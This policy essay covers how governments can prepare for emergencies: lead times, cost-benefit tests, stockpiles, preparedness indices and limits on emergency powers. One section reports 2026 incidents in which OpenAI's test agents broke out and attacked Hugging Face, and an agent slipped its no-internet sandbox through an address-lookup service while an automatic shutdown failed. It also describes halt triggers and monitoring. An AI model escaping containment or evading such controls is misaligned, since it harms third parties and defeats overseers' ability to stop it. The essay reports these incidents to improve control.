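The mayor could have written that rule in a quieter month. Governments can do much other work early too, such as passing laws, training staff and buying equipment. They can't know exactly what a better adviser will recommend, but they can reasonably guess which steps many good plans would share.

### Choosing what to start

A government can choose its preparations in four steps:

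1. List the actions that a good adviser might plausibly recommend.
2. Estimate the lead time of each.
3. Compare these lead times with the warning the government is likely to get.
4. Where the lead time is longer than the warning, start the parts that are slow, cheap and useful under many plans.

Today's AI can help with the list. Officials could ask several models for 100 different plans against the same threat and count which actions recur. If 70 plans need quick approval of diagnostic tests and only two need a particular drug, the approval rules should come first. Officials should also ask people who have run such programmes, since models trained on similar data may all miss the same thing.

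Suppose a health ministry expects three months' warning of a new airborne disease. The figures in the table are rough and invented.

| Action | Lead time | Cost of acting early | Useful against | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law allowing quick approval of tests | 24 months | Low | Almost any new disease | Pass it |
| Factory that can make several kinds of vaccine | 36 months | High | Many diseases | Get the land, permits and design |
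| Training people to trace contacts | 4 months | Medium | Many diseases | Train a few who can teach others |
| Buying masks | 2 months in normal times | Low | Most airborne diseases | Buy them |
| Leaflets about symptoms | 1 week | Low | One disease | Wait |

The factory is too expensive to build on a guess, but much of the delay comes before construction. If the land, permits and design take 18 of the 36 months and $20 million of the $500 million, doing only that part early halves the remaining lead time for 4% of the cost. Someone then has to renew the permits and update the design every few years.

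Planners should use the lead time for masks that they would face in the emergency, when every other country wants masks too. The masks seem to need no preparation because two months is less than three months, but the two-month estimate applies only when nobody else is buying.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests several things to start now, some of which fit these criteria better than others. Removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI is slow and cheap, and would help with almost any plan. Spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries would also help in many situations, but would cost far more. A legal framework for property in space is cheap to draft and slow to negotiate, but useful only if companies start competing for resources there.

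### When preparation pays

The test for building a vaccine factory early also works for preparation, except that the government pays the full cost *C* whether or not it ever needs what it bought. If *p* is the chance of needing it, *t* is the number of years it saves and *B* is the cost of each year of delay, preparing pays on average when

*p* × *t* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose a preparation costs $1 billion (*C*), has a 10% chance of proving necessary (*p*), and would then save two years (*t*) at $20 billion a year (*B*). The expected saving is $4 billion, so the government is $3 billion better off on average after subtracting the cost. Preparing is worthwhile as long as *p* is above *C*/(*t* × *B*), which is 2.5% here. Nobody can say whether the true chance is 8% or 12%, but people may be able to agree that it is more than 2.5%.

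The calculation favors preparation because it assumes that the preparation will work when needed and will cost nothing to maintain.

| Assumption | Lowest chance at which it pays |
|---|---|
| $1 billion once, and it always works | 2.5% |
| It works only half the time | 5% |
| It also costs $200 million a year for ten years, but always works | 7.5% |
| It costs that much to maintain and works half the time | 15% |

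In the last case, a preparation with a 10% chance of being needed loses money on average. A preparation also has to shorten the critical path to save time.

A preparation that no single threat would justify can still be worth its cost if it helps against several. Suppose there are four unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of happening. Spending $1 billion to prepare for any one of them would not be worthwhile, because the expected saving is only $400 million. If the same laboratory network would help against all four, the chance of needing it is about 3.9% and the expected saving is about $1.6 billion.

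### The instruments and how they fail

Giving officials emergency powers in advance can save months when the law would otherwise have to change first. After an outbreak of the MERS virus in 2015, South Korea gave officials the power to approve unlicensed diagnostic tests in an emergency. On 27 January 2020 they asked companies to develop Covid tests, and they approved the first one on 4 February. The United States already had a similar power and used it the same day, but only for a single government-designed test, which failed in many laboratories. US regulators waited until 29 February to let other qualified laboratories use their own tests without prior approval. South Korea, by contrast, had planned to use its power to bring in several suppliers.

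The law has to say what triggers the authority. A vague trigger such as "a serious threat" leaves people arguing in the middle of the emergency, while a precise one can go off by mistake. Suppose a real emergency begins in 1% of months, and the trigger catches 95% of these but also goes off in 2% of other months. About two-thirds of its alarms will be false, because ordinary months are so much more common. The first alarm should therefore unlock only steps that officials can easily reverse, such as calling up staff, and the larger powers should require confirmation.

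A reserve fund doesn't help if nobody puts money in it. In February 2016, President Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight the mosquito-borne Zika virus. The government already had a public health emergency fund, but it contained only about $57,000. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, after the summer mosquito season.

A contract signed in advance depends on the supplier still wanting the work. In 2010 US officials hired a small company, Newport Medical Instruments, to design a cheap ventilator for the national stockpile. A larger manufacturer bought Newport in 2012 and got out of the contract two years later without delivering any ventilators. Officials can reduce this risk by using two suppliers and paying them enough to keep capacity ready.

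Reserve staff often already work in the places that need them most. A nurse on a reserve list, for example, can't leave one overwhelmed hospital to help another. Reserves work better if they include retired people and people from unrelated jobs, who need regular training. Vaintrob, who proposes standby teams of AI experts, also warns that agencies drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when those safeguards matter most. A standby team should therefore bring a few simple checks it has already practised, such as testing a new system on a hundred old cases before using it on a live one.

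Equipment that people can change later, such as a system with replaceable encryption, costs more and covers only some possibilities. For example, a factory that can switch between two kinds of vaccine is little use if the best remedy is a pill.

Rehearsals can reveal these problems before they do harm, but someone has to fix them. In 2019 the US health department rehearsed a flu pandemic with 12 states. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge, and states had trouble getting supplies. Covid arrived a few months later, before the government had fixed either problem.

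### Masks in 2009 and 2020

The US Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of drugs and medical supplies, sent out 85 million N95 face masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Congress had paid for the protective equipment with emergency money in 2007 and 2009. Manufacturers asked the government to replace the masks immediately, but it never substantially restocked them.

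When Covid arrived, the stockpile had about 13 million N95 masks (Fortune, 2020). The health department placed its first bulk order on 12 March 2020, and the large deliveries were not due until the end of April. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2023), the department's internal auditor, concluded that the stockpile had not been ready to respond effectively.

Officials had reasons for leaving the shelves half empty. They spent most of the stockpile's money on rarer and deadlier threats. HSToday's *GAO*, a summary of a federal audit, puts ordinary purchases from 2015 to 2021 at nearly $5 billion, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. A former Obama administration official told CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* that the government had concentrated on developing new types of mask because it expected to buy existing ones quickly on the open market.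 That would have been sensible for a local disaster, but in the pandemic hospitals around the world were trying to buy masks in the same weeks.

A stockpile should last until new supplies arrive, so its size should be daily use multiplied by lead time. In early 2020 the health department estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion N95 masks a year, or about 9.6 million a day. Seven weeks' supply, enough to last from the first order to the large deliveries, would have been about 470 million. Even the 85 million sent out in 2009 would have lasted only nine days. At about a dollar each, 470 million masks would have cost less than a tenth of what the stockpile spent from 2015 to 2021.

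That cost would recur, because manufacturers guarantee the masks for only about five years. One solution is to pay a supplier to hold extra stock and sell the oldest masks to its ordinary customers. According to GAO, the department used Covid relief money for contracts in which suppliers manage the stock. Plans go out of date too. GAO also found that nobody had updated the stockpile's main guidance document since 2014 and that it did not reflect which agency was now responsible.

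### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, produces it with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. In the first edition, published in October 2019, the United States came first with 83.5. More than a million Americans have since died of Covid, and the country's death rate was worse than in most rich countries.

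Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that the index did not predict death rates up to July 2020, or how soon countries detected their first case. Countries with more travellers from China found cases sooner, whatever their score. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among Britain and the larger EU countries, better-prepared countries at first had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 better-prepared countries had lower death rates (−0.55).

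Comparisons of reported deaths also make countries that count well look worse. A country with few laboratories can miss most of its Covid deaths, and a country with a young population will have fewer deaths. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks explained much of why highly developed countries seemed to do worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no link between the index and reported cases, but after correcting for missing data, a 10% higher score was associated with about 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days.

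The study most favourable to the index is *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023). It compares scores with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the usual number, in 183 countries. Higher scores were associated with slightly more excess deaths before adjusting for age, and with fewer after adjusting (a correlation of −0.39). But the result did not hold when the researchers used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, as the GHS Index website discloses.

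Even if the link is real, preparation may not be the cause. In the same study, a rating of government effectiveness correlated more strongly with fewer deaths (−0.60) than the whole index did. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021, but that the link was weaker among rich countries alone and among poorer countries alone. So the index seems to measure wealth and good government as much as preparation.

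I think the studies support some preparations more than others. In Jang and colleagues' analysis, early detection was still associated with fewer deaths, which is a reason to pay for laboratories and disease monitoring. Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between rehearsals and deaths, but the index mainly records whether a country held a rehearsal, and gives credit even if nobody acted on the results. Leaders in a country with a high score may also fail to follow their own plans.

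### OpenAI's halt system

In 2026 OpenAI had to use such preparations several times in a few months. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy, defines levels of dangerous capability in advance. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject them. If a model reaches the highest level, "Critical", the company has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

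This trigger proved hard to apply. In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts thought the models might already have reached the critical level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and in August it said it was rewriting the policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the policy's text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

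The company also adopted a more precise rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run.

On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up internet addresses. The alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, well within the limits. The rule was clear, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

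OpenAI then stopped running its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and asking people to attack the system to find other gaps. The pause lasted until 1 October. Setting such conditions is good practice because a pause without them may end when people lose patience, though OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

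OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system the company now uses to track and stop its models. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. It also halts output if Control Room itself breaks down, so a fault like September's should cause an unnecessary pause rather than an uncontrolled run. If this system had been in place in September and staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have stopped in under 19 minutes instead of about two hours and 48 minutes.

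An even faster switch would save almost no time. If the alert takes 30 minutes and staff use all of the next 30 to decide, the halt accounts for about 1% of the total time. AI could shorten the other two steps by detecting problems sooner and helping staff rule out false alarms. OpenAI can act this quickly because it controls its own computers. A government that wanted to stop a company's training run would need legal authority to order the halt, and probably staff to check that the company had obeyed.

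### Leaving the preparation to later AI

Governments should delay some of this preparation, because AI will soon do it better and more cheaply. The earlier example of the $1 billion preparation shows how to decide whether to wait. Suppose the 10% chance that it will be needed is spread over the next ten years, at about 1% a year, and that in two years AI will be able to do the same work for half the price. Waiting would save $500 million, but it would also leave a 2% chance that the emergency comes first and costs an extra $40 billion. That is an expected loss of $800 million, which is more than the saving, so the government should start now.

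Waiting would be better if AI would cut the cost by more than 80%. A cut that large may be realistic for writing contingency plans or translating leaflets, which are almost entirely paperwork, but it is less likely for stocking a warehouse with masks, training a nurse or negotiating a treaty.

The answer also depends on when the danger is greatest. If AI itself may cause the emergency, much of the risk could come during the two years the government spends waiting for better AI. If half of the 10% risk falls in those years, the expected loss from waiting rises to $2 billion, which is more than the preparation costs.

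### Abuse of emergency powers

Another objection is that governments abuse emergency powers. The most notorious case is Germany in February 1933, when President Hindenburg used an emergency article of the constitution to suspend basic rights after a fire at the parliament building. The decree stayed in force until 1945. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared many countries and found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the government more emergency power. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

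This objection is strong against broad powers but weaker against narrow ones, such as permission to approve a diagnostic test, because a government can do little else with them. A law can also prevent the person who gains the power from deciding alone that the trigger has been met. For example, a parliament could require an independent health agency to confirm an outbreak and let courts review the decision.

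An expiry date helps only if renewal is difficult. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept it in force for more than 45 years by renewing it every year. Under South Africa's stricter constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60%. The drawback is that a minority can end powers the country still needs.

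If legislators don't write emergency powers in advance, they may write them in a panic. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament allowed the government to rule by decree with no end date, and did not vote to end this until June. Powers written calmly can have better limits, but whoever wins the next election can also use them. A government should therefore rely where it can on preparations that need no special powers, such as stockpiles, contracts and finished permits.
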